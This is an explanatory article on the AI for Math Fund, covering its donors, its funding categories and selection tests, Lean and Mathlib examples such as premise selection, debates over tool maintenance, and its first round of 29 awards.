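# The AI for Math Fund: what it pays for and how applicants are chosen

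## The fund, its donor and the computer-checked mathematics it supports

The AI for Math Fund is a grant programme for projects that apply artificial intelligence and machine learning to mathematics. The trading firm XTX Markets pays for it, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., runs it. The fund opened on 5 December 2024 with $9.2 million, and later commitments had raised the total to $31.5 million by March 2026. In *AI for Math fund*, a blog post about the launch, the mathematician Terence Tao described the fund's focus as automated theorem proving, which means getting computers to find proofs.

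The fund pays for software, datasets, teaching and riskier research ideas. Readers need to know what a proof assistant is to understand much of this work.

### How a computer checks a proof

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, are programs in which people write mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, begins its Lean tutorial with the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

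In words, the proof goes like this. A number is even if it is some number added to itself. So if m and n are even, then m = a + a and n = b + b for some numbers a and b. Adding them gives a + a + b + b, which is the same as (a + b) + (a + b), and that is again a number added to itself. In Lean the argument can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
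  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

The line that starts with `example` is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, gives the names `hm` and `hn` to the assumptions that they are even, and ends with the claim. Everything after `by` is the proof, and each of its lines is a tactic, a command that carries out one or more steps. Tactics act on the goal, the proposition still to be proved. As *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) explains, a tactic can generate new goals, and the proof is complete only when every goal is closed.

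The two `obtain` lines take the numbers a and b out of the assumptions. `use a + b` names the number that, added to itself, should give m + n. That leaves an equation to prove, m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). `rw` replaces m with a + a and n with b + b, and `ring` proves the resulting equation, because the two sides are equal by the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. If the author had written `use a` by mistake, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

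The word `Even` comes from Mathlib, the large shared library of computer-checked mathematics written for Lean. Lean itself supplies the logic, the natural numbers and basic arithmetic, but most of the mathematics is in Mathlib. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) gives prime numbers as an example: Lean defines the number 2, but the definition of "prime" and the theorem that 2 is prime are both in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard said in a 2026 talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, that by April 2026 Mathlib had 2.25 million lines of code and had taken eight and a half years to write. The talk was about his project at Imperial College London to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

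Mathlib also contains a theorem, `Nat.even_add`, that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd. Anyone who knows of it can prove the example in one line, but in a library of millions of lines, a person or a program can easily spend longer looking for a result than using it. Picking the known results in a library that are likely to help prove a given statement is called premise selection.

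Formalization means rewriting a definition, statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant. Doing this by hand is slow because a formal proof must include the obvious steps that a proof written for people skips, and it can cite only what somebody has already formalized, not centuries of published work. In autoformalization, an AI system does the rewriting, starting from ordinary mathematical text. Buzzard recalled that this looked hard in 2023 because the internet had billions of lines of Python for a model to learn from but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of ordinary sentences paired with their Lean translations.

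A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If an AI system translated "even" as "leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2", Lean might accept a proof about odd numbers. The risk is greatest with complicated definitions. Buzzard asked an AI to formalize the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which he needed. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself.

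### The founding announcement

Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets announced the fund together and invited researchers, companies, nonprofits, mathematicians and software engineers to propose projects for grants of up to $1 million. Alex Gerko, the founder and co-CEO of XTX Markets, said he wanted to give mathematicians the tools they need and expected mathematics to be the next science that AI would transform. Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, thought that bringing AI and mathematics together could advance fundamental mathematics and also improve AI reasoning and the writing of verifiable code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet their specification.

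In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Kalil said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant, or copilot, that would help mathematicians the way such assistants already helped programmers. It might later help mathematicians, or the AI itself, make new discoveries.

XTX Markets uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments, and trades over $250 billion a day with a staff of a little over 250. When the fund launched, the company's research cluster had more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI models train. XTX was already a large donor to mathematics. Since 2017 it had given more than £250 million to charities, including over £50 million to British charities and educational institutions for mathematics education and research. Its earlier projects included a $10 million prize for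 AI models (Irrera and Lee, 2024).

Gerko has also funded the software that the fund's Lean projects depend on. In 2025 he donated $10 million to the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains and expands the Mathlib library, and to a new interface for Lean (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Renaissance Philanthropy also houses the Mathlib Initiative. The organisation generally sets up time-limited funds, each built around a thesis and led by experts in the field, and says it helped raise or direct more than $214 million in philanthropic money in its first year.

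### Two tests and the reasoning behind them

Every project must be less likely to happen "in a business-as-usual scenario" and must have the potential to advance the field as a whole. The first condition, which was already in the founding announcement, excludes software that a company would have built anyway, however good it is. The second excludes tools that only their makers would use.

According to *AI for Math Fund*, Renaissance Philanthropy's page on the 2025 winners, the fund looks for work that would benefit the whole field but that no single university group or company has enough reason to take on. The page's examples are production-quality open-source tools, larger and more varied datasets for training AI models, and tools that are easier for mathematicians to use. As with other shared goods, a group that builds a reliable search tool for Mathlib and gives it away pays for all the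 work, while every Lean user benefits, including the group's competitors, so each group has reason to wait for another to build it.

On the day the fund launched, Morrison (2024) wrote in *AI for Math fund*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that a dozen pieces of basic infrastructure were missing or inadequate. These included a standard way for Lean to communicate with language models, better tools for extracting training data and a general-purpose tool for premise selection. Morrison hoped the fund would insist on tools people actually use rather than research notes about tools that do not work in practice.

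Premise selection shows why ordinary research projects rarely produce such tools. Jason Rute, another participant in Morrison's thread, described what a usable version would require. Somebody has to design a model that is fast and cheap and can handle new definitions. Somebody else has to work out where to store the data it searches, how to update that data when the library changes, and whether the tool should run on the user's machine or on a server. They also need to know what mathematicians want from it. Rute worried that the tools being built at the time, including his own, took too little account of the people who would use them.

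Shreyas Srinivas blamed the universities, saying that academic hiring does not reward this kind of contribution, so researchers have little reason to spend years on it. Steven Clontz replied that winning a grant like this one would count in a researcher's favour at some institutions, but conceded that this does not scale.

Despite the incentive problem, some shared tools get built because their makers need them. Leni Aniva, the main developer of Pantograph, a tool that lets other programs interact with Lean, said in the same discussion that it was a vital part of an ongoing research project and would be maintained as long as the project continued. A single project is less likely to pay for the work of making its tool fit everyone else's needs. Srinivas raised a harder problem for the fund, which is who will maintain the tools, and who will pay the maintainers, when a grant ends after at most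 24 months.

Neither of the fund's tests covers whether faster progress in AI for mathematics is a good thing. Some readers who discussed Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement on GreaterWrong, a site where people debate AI risk, were not sure that it is. One objected that better mathematical ability might speed up automated AI research, and that the fund would draw talented people into work on AI capabilities. Another answered that programming ability matters more for that danger, and that mathematical AI is critical to "guaranteed safe AI", a research agenda for obtaining provable assurances about how AI systems behave. The first reader thought that agenda too speculative to support the argument. Their disagreement depends largely on whether proofs about AI systems will become practical.

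### Kalil's case for proof-checking tools

Kalil argued in his April 2025 essay *Proof Positive* that governments and companies should put serious money into AI tools for checking proofs. Mathematicians can establish a theorem only by proving it, but proofs can contain errors, are hard to verify, and are getting longer. His example was an error in a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby, where a missing symbol made the argument invalid. A researcher found it during the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kalil asked how many other mistakes old proofs might contain.

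Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, describe exactly what went wrong. Roby was studying divided powers, which play the part of xⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! may be impossible. From a module M over a ring R (roughly, a space of vectors whose scalars come from R) he built an algebra, $\Gamma_R(M)$. Suppose one now wants to move from R to another ring of scalars, S. The correct rule is

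$$S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \simeq \Gamma_S(S \otimes_R M),$$

where the symbol $S \otimes_R$ stands for the change of scalars. One may build the algebra first and change the scalars afterwards, or change the scalars of M first and then build. Roby had proved this rule himself in an earlier paper. When he cited it in 1965 he wrote $\Gamma_S(M)$ on the right-hand side, leaving out the change of scalars on M, and he then relied on the false version.

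The theorem still holds, although this argument for it failed. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a similar proof that avoids the mistake, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing a construction based on the same idea. Other mathematicians rely on the result, because divided powers underlie crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The case is therefore good evidence that a mistake can go unnoticed for decades even in important work, but weaker evidence that false theorems are common. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a better example of what checking can save. Anthropic, the AI company, recounts that a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into the verification of Andrew Wiles's 1993 argument, and that Wiles needed a year to repair it.

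Kalil expected the benefits to extend to software and encryption. He wrote that an AI proof-checker could examine security protocols before attackers exploit them and help developers write "hack-proof" code. Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of error, but "hack-proof" is too strong, because a proof covers only what the specification covers, and an attacker may find a route that the specification left out.

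In April 2025 Kalil wrote that AI could help check some proofs but couldn't reason like a mathematician, that it was less effective in new areas with little structure or data, and that the field was years away from AI that could produce completely novel proofs at the frontier of research. Even a year later, Buzzard could not see a path to formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029. Then, between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of it, in about 13 million lines. People set some priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. AI has also gone beyond checking proofs since Kalil's remarks. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project, which formalized a known proof, with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis,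 which produced new mathematics.

The Fermat proof also bears on the fund's reasoning about incentives, because a company had reason to pay for a spectacular proof and drew on shared work to produce it. Its agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and a related one. The proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the library had around 3,000 proposed changes open, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, and its reviewers were reluctant to take on code written by AI. The Mathlib Initiative spends some of its money on hiring professional reviewers.

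## The four funding categories of the first call

The fund's December 2024 call had four categories: production-grade software tools, datasets, field building and breakthrough ideas. Masson (2024), in *AI, Math, Open Source Funding Opportunity*, forwarded the full text, with examples for each category, to colleagues who work on Sakai, open-source software for running university courses. The call was not limited to Lean, and Constantin (2024), in *AI for Math Fund announcement*, encouraged users of Metamath, an older proof-checking system, to apply.

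### Production-grade software tools

The fund's first example of a software tool was one for autoformalization. Suppose a mathematician writes "every bounded increasing sequence converges". In Lean, that sentence and a proof of it can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (u : ℕ → ℝ) (hmono : Monotone u) (hbdd : BddAbove (Set.range u)) :
    ∃ L, Filter.Tendsto u Filter.atTop (nhds L) :=
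  ⟨_, tendsto_atTop_ciSup hmono hbdd⟩
```

An autoformalization tool has to supply what the English sentence leaves out. The symbol `ℝ` makes the terms real numbers, and without that the claim can fail. For example, the fractions 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on increase towards √2, which is not a fraction, so they have no limit among the fractions. The tool also has to decide whether an "increasing" sequence may repeat a term (`Monotone` allows it). A research paper involves many such choices. A team described in EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) later won a grant to translate whole papers.

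The fund also wanted tools that turn formal proofs back into readable text. The last line of the example cites a Mathlib theorem by name and applies it to the two assumptions. That is enough for Lean to check the proof, but a reader learns very little from it. A readable version would explain that the sequence converges to its least upper bound, because some term comes as close to that bound as one likes and all later terms stay at least as close. The need has grown since 2024, because few people will learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true by reading the Lean proof that Claude wrote.

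Other tools would suggest the next tactic, a relevant theorem or a whole proof. Here a good suggestion would be `tendsto_atTop_ciSup`, a name few beginners would guess. Lean checks whatever the tool proposes, so a bad suggestion wastes the user's time but does not make Lean accept a false proof.

Links to computer algebra systems would divide the work differently. These systems manipulate formulas quickly but do not normally prove that their answers are right. One of them can find the factorization

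$$x^4+4=(x^2+2x+2)(x^2-2x+2),$$

and Lean's `ring` tactic can then confirm it by multiplying out the right-hand side. Finding the factors is the harder job. Anton Leykin, who later won a grant to connect Lean with the algebra system Macaulay2, hopes to lay the groundwork for an interface to other systems too, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*.

The fund's last example was a large collaboration platform for mathematicians. Proof assistants make this practical because a project leader can divide a long proof into smaller results and accept a stranger's proof of one without checking every step by hand.

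### From research prototype to production-grade tool

A research prototype is finished once its makers have measured how well it works, but a production-grade tool has to keep working for other people, on their own projects and with whatever version of Lean they have. Premise selection is an example of how much extra work this takes.

In a paper, a premise selector can do well by finding the right theorems in one fixed copy of Mathlib on the researchers' own computers. In Morrison's thread, Jason Rute asked about speed, cost and storage, but also about day-to-day use. He asked whether the tool would work across recent versions of Lean, and whether Lean could automatically send the server the user's version number. He also asked whether mathematicians would mind sending unpublished work to somebody else's server, and whether they should call the tool as a tactic or through their editor.

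Six months later, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, presented LeanPremise, a tool that answers many of these questions. Its model turns the current goal into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same for every theorem and definition available at that point. It then picks the ones whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the goal's, as measured by

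$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. During training, the model learns to give similar vectors to a goal and the premises used in its human-written proof, and to keep other premises further away.

This method needs little computation per request because a server can compute the vectors for Mathlib in advance. A request usually takes about one second on a server without a GPU. The largest version of the model has 82 million parameters, and training it took the equivalent of six and a half days on one GPU. Leading AI provers of the time used models of around 7 billion parameters and made thousands of attempts at a single theorem, which made them impractical for most Lean users.

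The server prepares the vectors for particular releases of Lean and Mathlib, according to the tool's page in Lean's package registry (Reservoir, *premise selection*). Lean uploads a user's new definitions and theorems, up to a limit, and the server keeps the vectors of recent uploads to avoid recomputing them. It does not link these to the user's identity, but the user's statements still leave their computer, so Rute's privacy question is only partly settled. A user can also set Lean to switch to MePo, an older method that needs no language model, when the network fails.

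Zhu and colleagues built LeanPremise for use in a hammer, a tool that sends a goal and selected premises to an external automatic prover and, if the prover succeeds, reconstructs the proof inside the proof assistant. They tested their hammer with several premise selectors on 500 Mathlib theorems kept out of the training data. The percentages below count a theorem as proved if any of the hammer's four settings proved it.

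| Premise selector | Can users call it in Lean? | Does it accept new premises? | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.9% |
| Random forest (an older machine-learning method) | Yes | No | 19.1% at most |
| ReProver (a language-model method) | No | No | 22.3% |
| MePo | Yes | Yes | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | Yes | Yes | 33.3% |

Even with the premises from the human-written proofs, the hammer proved only 43.0% of the theorems, so finding the right premises is only part of the problem. The tool was also less useful outside Mathlib. On theorems from six other Lean projects, the hammer's default setting proved 20.7% on average with LeanPremise and 14.9% with no premises. In two of the projects, LeanPremise made no difference.

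In December 2025 Lean gained a standard way to call such tools. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025), users can add `+suggestions` to certain tactics, and the premise selector they have set up will supply the theorems. The developers renamed the feature "library suggestions" because they did not expect users to know the research literature on premise selection. They also made it skip deprecated theorems. Suggesting these might never lower a benchmark score, but it would annoy users whose proofs later stopped working. Lean had no premise selector of its own then, but it now has a default one that, according to Lean's documentation, also draws on theorems in the user's current file.

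LeanPremise is also slight evidence against the fund's reasoning about incentives, since Zhu and colleagues built a practical, open-source tool without the fund's money. They still depended on non-commercial support from the US National Science Foundation and Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up research organisations.

### Datasets

LeanPremise also shows what a dataset of formalized proofs contains. Zhu and colleagues took 206,005 proofs and recorded 469,965 proof states, each consisting of a goal and the available assumptions. They matched every state with the premises used in its proof, about 12 on average, which gave 5.8 million pairs. Some of these premises don't appear in the proof's text because automatic tactics such as `simp` use theorems without naming them. When the researchers trained a model on cruder data, which among other things left out premises from `simp` and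 `rw`, the hammer's success rate on a validation set fell from 37.6% to 35.2%.

The fund also asked for collections of problems, theorems, proofs and explanations in ordinary language. These can supply the informal half of the paired examples that Buzzard found missing in 2023. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes Buzzard's grant, which is for a public dataset of formalized statements from recent journal papers.

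Benchmarks and training environments were another example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them, like the 500 theorems in the hammer test. In a training environment, a model proposes a tactic, the proof assistant returns the remaining goals or an error, and the model tries again. The model can learn from a very large number of attempts because no person has to mark them.

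The fund's remaining example was data for program verification and secure code generation. One entry might contain a list-sorting program, a specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The specification must require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

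Renaissance Philanthropy's shorter announcement also mentioned verifiable code, but under software tools. Both versions treated it as one of several uses of theorem proving. The fund's stated aim was to create AI technologies "valuable for mathematicians" and to spread their use. UCSC's *Open Call* (2024), a notice to science faculty at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave the purpose as speeding up automated theorem proving and its use in mathematics. AI safety was not part of the aim or of any category. By contrast, the British research agency ARIA funds formal verification expressly so that people can deploy AI safely. It plans to demonstrate the methods of its *Safeguarded AI* programme in areas such as secure software, energy grid balancing and clinical trial design. Better proof tools from the AI for Math Fund might help that work.

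### Field building

Field building covered textbooks, courses, documentation and support for proof assistants, and interfaces that connect them to AI tools. Universities had already taught more than 50 courses using Lean by May 2025, according to the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Good documentation helps mathematicians who understand a theorem but do not know what Mathlib calls it. Good interfaces help people who know little Lean, such as machine-learning researchers who work in Python, by letting their programs send Lean a tactic and read back the new goals.

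Some readers hoped for a broader scope. In reply to Masson, Shoji Kajita suggested an AI tool for managing students' handwritten mathematics assignments. This would have helped mathematics teachers, but it was quite different from the fund's examples, which were about teaching people to use proof assistants and connecting these tools to AI.

### Breakthrough ideas

The fund set this category aside for high-risk ideas with a large possible benefit. One example was estimating how difficult each part of a proof will be. Suppose an AI system plans a proof that depends on three smaller results. If it could estimate that one of them was probably too hard to prove, it could drop the plan before spending hours on the other two. Morrison wanted data for the same purpose, to train models that estimate how likely a statement is to be true and how long its proof is likely to be.

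Another example was "novel mathematical implications of proofs formalized type-theoretically". Lean is based on type theory, in which a proof is itself a mathematical object that people and programs can analyze. For instance, a proof that there is always a larger prime number may contain a method for calculating one. The fund let applicants suggest what else such analysis might reveal.

The last example was formalizing proof complexity, the study of how long the shortest proof of a statement must be under a given set of rules. That length can depend heavily on the rules. People see at once that if n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, at least two must share a hole. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proofs of this fact grow exponentially with n in resolution, a simple system of logic that many automatic provers build on. Designers of AI provers can learn from such results which methods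 cannot work on certain problems, however fast the computer.

### What Lean users wanted from the fund

The call's software examples were mostly finished products, such as a tool that translates mathematics into Lean. Much of Morrison's list of missing infrastructure consisted of the underlying tools that such products need. Morrison wanted a command for formalizing text, built on a standard link to language models, which Lean lacked. The list also included a replacement for the ageing program that lets outside software run Lean commands, a way to use it from Python, and a shared library for searching through possible proofs. Morrison also wanted a tool to find every `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof, in public projects and reload each one exactly as it stood. These missing proofs would give AI systems real problems to work on.

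Leni Aniva expected separate groups to build separate tools, such as one for extracting data and another for searching for proofs. Rute had no objection as long as the tools worked together. He thought such compatibility had been a great strength of Lean and Mathlib so far, and that a collection of haphazard libraries would be painful to use.

A participant called GasStationManager pointed out that the people most motivated to build a tool are those who need it for something else. Many of them come from AI or mathematics and are not Lean experts, so GasStationManager suggested pairing them with people who are. Aniva thought users could simply file feature requests, but GasStationManager replied that the tool they need may not exist yet.

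The Lean FRO has since taken on some of this work. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes plans to expand Nerodia, which lets Python programs call Lean, and to distribute a tool called lean-beam with Lean so that AI agents can use it everywhere. Such a common, supported interface is close to what Rute asked for.

### Who maintains a tool when the grant ends

Shreyas Srinivas's question about who would maintain the tools, and who would pay for it, is especially awkward for software that depends on Mathlib. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as one of the fastest-growing of its kind and discusses how to let it change without overloading its maintainers. When the maintainers rename a theorem or change a definition, someone may have to update every tool that relied on the old version.

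The replies in Morrison's thread offered partial answers. Aniva could hand Pantograph over to other researchers in the same Stanford laboratory, which works as long as the laboratory is interested. GasStationManager hoped others would extend tools once their makers published the code. The fund's open-source rule allows this but provides no money for it.

Srinivas also worried about academic credit, so Steven Clontz proposed a journal of short papers about mathematical infrastructure, which would give promotion committees something familiar to count. Srinivas agreed that it might help but wanted universities to take a broader view of scholarship. Clontz agreed and called this the harder problem.

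In July 2025 Alex Gerko made a separate gift of $10 million, which addressed part of the maintenance problem. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to the Lean FRO to make Lean easier to use, including through more natural language, and half went to Mathlib to create the Mathlib Initiative. Volunteers could not easily have set up such an organisation themselves. Massot (2025) wrote in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* that nobody in the community was competent to handle payroll, hiring and legal questions, or even willing to learn.

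The Mathlib Initiative's first priority was reviewing proposed changes to Mathlib. When it wrote its first roadmap, for October 2025 to September 2026, it counted a backlog of about 300 proposals, with a median wait of around two weeks. It aimed to answer within a week in 90% of review rounds. By the time of the Fermat proof, the active queue was about twice as long as that backlog, so paid reviewers had not shortened it, although they may have been answering faster while more proposals arrived.

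Gerko's gift pays people to maintain Lean and Mathlib, which most of the fund's Lean tools need. It covers maintenance of a grantee's own tool only if the tool becomes part of Lean or Mathlib, as the premise selection command did. The gift may still make other tools easier to maintain. Projects update to new versions of Mathlib at different times, so a new project often cannot build on two existing ones at once. The Initiative planned common standards and automatic tools to keep projects on compatible versions.

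The gift does less to help researchers get academic credit. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative*, a 2025 job advertisement, offered reviewers $320 to $640 a day for at least one day a week, in a role designed to fit around an academic post. Researchers could now earn money for maintaining Mathlib, but universities could still ignore that work when hiring.

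## The first round: rules, review, advisors and the 29 awards

Individuals and teams anywhere in the world could apply to the first round, whether or not they belonged to a university or company. According to the call that Masson forwarded, they needed a strong background in formal verification (proving that programs or chips meet their specifications), AI, proof assistants or mathematics. In UCSC's notice, a track record was only typical of successful applicants, and the list of fields included dependent type theory, the kind of logic Lean uses, but not mathematics. The forwarded call was therefore more encouraging for mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant.

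A grant could pay up to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work. Grantees had to make all their code, data and research results public and post preprints in open repositories. Companies also had to keep the project separate from their normal business.

Suppose a start-up sells software that checks chip designs, and its engineers want to build a Lean tactic for proving inequalities between real numbers. Mathematicians need the tactic but the company's customers don't, so the company has no plans to build it without a grant. One founder has a doctorate in formal verification, and the team would publish everything. This project meets the conditions. If a large customer had asked for the tactic and the company had already scheduled it for its next release, the project would not meet them, even if the company published all the code, because the grant would be paying for the company's normal business.

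### From web form to decision

The start-up would have begun with a web form, due on 10 January 2025, that took less than an hour to fill in. If the fund liked the idea, it would have invited the team to write a full proposal by 3 March and then interviewed them about it. The fund planned to make its decisions between 7 and 11 April.

Applicants had five weeks from the launch, including the Christmas holidays, to send the form, and then a little over seven weeks to finish a full proposal. The form was short, so unsuccessful applicants lost an hour instead of weeks, but it left little room to explain an unusual idea. Charles Severance, who works on Sakai and read the call in Masson's thread, thought the call was "really friendly" and half wished he worked in the field.

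UCSC warned its researchers that Renaissance Philanthropy could change the timetable. Asanache (2025) announced the awards on 17 September in *AI For Math Fund Announces $18 Million In Grants*, five months after the planned decision week. One winning team, at EPFL in Lausanne, says on its website that its project was approved in summer 2025.

### The advisors

On the day of the launch, Constantin named seven advisors without giving their posts or fields. Terence Tao was a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Anima Anandkumar was a professor of computing at Caltech and had been a senior director of AI research at the chipmaker Nvidia. Albert Q. Jiang was a researcher at the French AI company Mistral. Jia Deng, at Princeton, and Sean Welleck, at Carnegie Mellon, worked on machine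 learning, including its use in theorem proving. Simon Frieder, at Oxford, studied how well language models do mathematics. The seventh advisor was Mike Frumkin.

Much less is public about what the advisors did. The launch announcement promised a rigorous assessment of proposals. When the awards came out, Tao wrote that he served on the advisory board, but did not say whether its members read proposals, interviewed applicants or voted. The forwarded call doesn't specify this either.

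The question matters because the field is small and advisors often work on the same problems as applicants. Welleck, for example, co-authored DSLean, a 2026 framework for connecting Lean to other languages. One winning team is connecting Lean to an algebra system and compares its design with DSLean.

### 280 submissions and twice the money

The fund received 280 submissions and made 29 awards, a success rate of about 10%. According to the University of Cambridge, there were so many good applications that XTX Markets doubled the money to $18 million. At the same average award size, the original $9.2 million would have paid for about 15 awards, a success rate close to 5%. The published totals do not include how many applicants reached the full proposal, so outsiders cannot tell which stage was harder to pass.

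The average award was about $620,000, but the amounts varied widely. The University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) describes one of the smaller awards, worth about $155,000. The two researchers who received it are using language models to prove or disprove mathematical conjectures that arise when engineers check that software, such as a robot's controller, behaves as intended.

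The University of Melbourne's *University researcher awarded $1.5m to advance AI in mathematics* reports a grant of US$1 million, the maximum, for a project with the Czech Technical University in Prague. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a grant of about the same size to build AI assistants for Isabelle. Sheffield leads that project with teams in Copenhagen and London, so even a grant near the maximum may pay for only a few people at each institution.

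Most of the projects involve Lean. In *AI for Math fund projects*, a discussion on the Lean chat server (Morrison, Gadgil and colleagues, 2025), Kim Morrison found that 17 of the 29 published abstracts mention Lean explicitly. Leni Aniva, whose team won an award, noticed that Renaissance Philanthropy had changed the text of the team's proposal before publishing it, so the project descriptions online are not always the applicants' own words.

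Renaissance Philanthropy's page of winners gives a total of 29 awards but lists only 28 titles. It names five themes, such as "key dataset development" and "high-ambition moonshots", but doesn't assign projects to them or to the call's four categories. The categories in this table are therefore inferences from the project descriptions.

| Project | Where the team works | Closest category (inferred) |
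|---|---|---|
| Document-Level Autoformalization | EPFL | Software tools |
| A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements | Imperial College London | Datasets |
| Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases | MIT, East Anglia | Software tools and datasets |
| Bridging Proof and Computation | South Carolina, Georgia Tech, Warwick, Cornell | Software tools |
| LeanTutor | Berkeley | Field building |
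| A Principled Approach to Proof Search | UCLA, Princeton | Breakthrough ideas |
| New Categorical and Topological Foundations for AI and Machine Learning | Cambridge | Breakthrough ideas |

### Translating whole papers

The EPFL team wants to formalize whole documents because a sentence in a paper often depends on something many pages earlier. Suppose page 2 of a paper says that all rings are commutative, which means that ab = ba for any two elements. Page 20 then says that in any ring

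$$(a+b)^2=a^2+2ab+b^2.$$

A program that translates page 20 alone will leave out the assumption and produce a false statement. For square matrices, which form a ring, the left-hand side expands to a² + ab + ba + b², and ab and ba can differ.

According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization*, the team will combine language models with automated symbolic reasoning in a framework based on Lean blueprints. A blueprint is a plan that divides a long proof into definitions and smaller results, records which depend on which, and links each to its Lean version. A program can then work on one piece at a time and still look up what that piece relies on.

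One of the investigators, Maryna Viazovska, won a Fields Medal for proving which packing of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions. In April 2026 she and others from the project reported progress on formalizing that proof, according to EPFL. They combined human work with Gauss, an autoformalization system from Math, Inc., so the result does not test EPFL's own framework. An EPFL laboratory has also built a browser-based workspace for writing Lean proofs with help from an AI assistant.

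### Stating theorems without proving them

Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial is formalizing what recent theorems say and leaving out the proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state in this way:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Most modern theorems are much harder to state because Mathlib lacks the objects they are about. Somebody must define those objects first, and the definitions may depend on others that are also missing.

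Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* sets a goal of hundreds of statements from leading journals such as the *Annals of Mathematics*. The grant pays for four researchers over two years, according to Jasutan. None of the work was public when Ilin, Buzzard and Marti discussed it in December 2025 (*a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*). Buzzard thought it would be a bit ridiculous to publish ten statements and expected to need about another year. Marti complained that existing datasets treat every problem as self-contained, which does not suit research mathematics, where people have to write the definitions first.

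According to *The Annals Challenge*, on Buzzard's Xena blog, the team has since released 50 statements. They cover about 20% of the papers that the *Annals* has published since 2020. The team also added many of the new definitions to Mathlib, which partly addresses Marti's complaint because other projects can now use them. Fifty is still well short of hundreds, and Buzzard expects the remaining papers to be very difficult. For example, a paper's main theorem might mention the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold.

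When Imperial announced the grant, Jasutan wrote that AI and proof assistants could handle only school-level mathematics. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has made that out of date, but it probably makes the dataset more useful, because AI systems that can write long proofs need hard theorems to work on, and experts still have to make sure each formal statement means what it should.

### Connecting Lean to a database of number theory

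The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) is an online encyclopedia of number theory. It contains over a billion concrete statements, such as computed properties of particular elliptic curves (curves with equations like y² = x³ + ax + b). Mathlib has about 100,000 results, most of them more general. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* describes a plan to connect the two with new Lean tactics.

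Nobody could formally prove a billion statements in advance, so the team will make the database's facts available inside Mathlib as assertions that don't yet have formal proofs, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*. A mathematician or an AI system can look through thousands of these assertions while searching for a proof, but only the ones used in the finished proof need formal proofs. David Roe, one of the investigators, says the facts one might consider during a search vastly outnumber those one finally needs.

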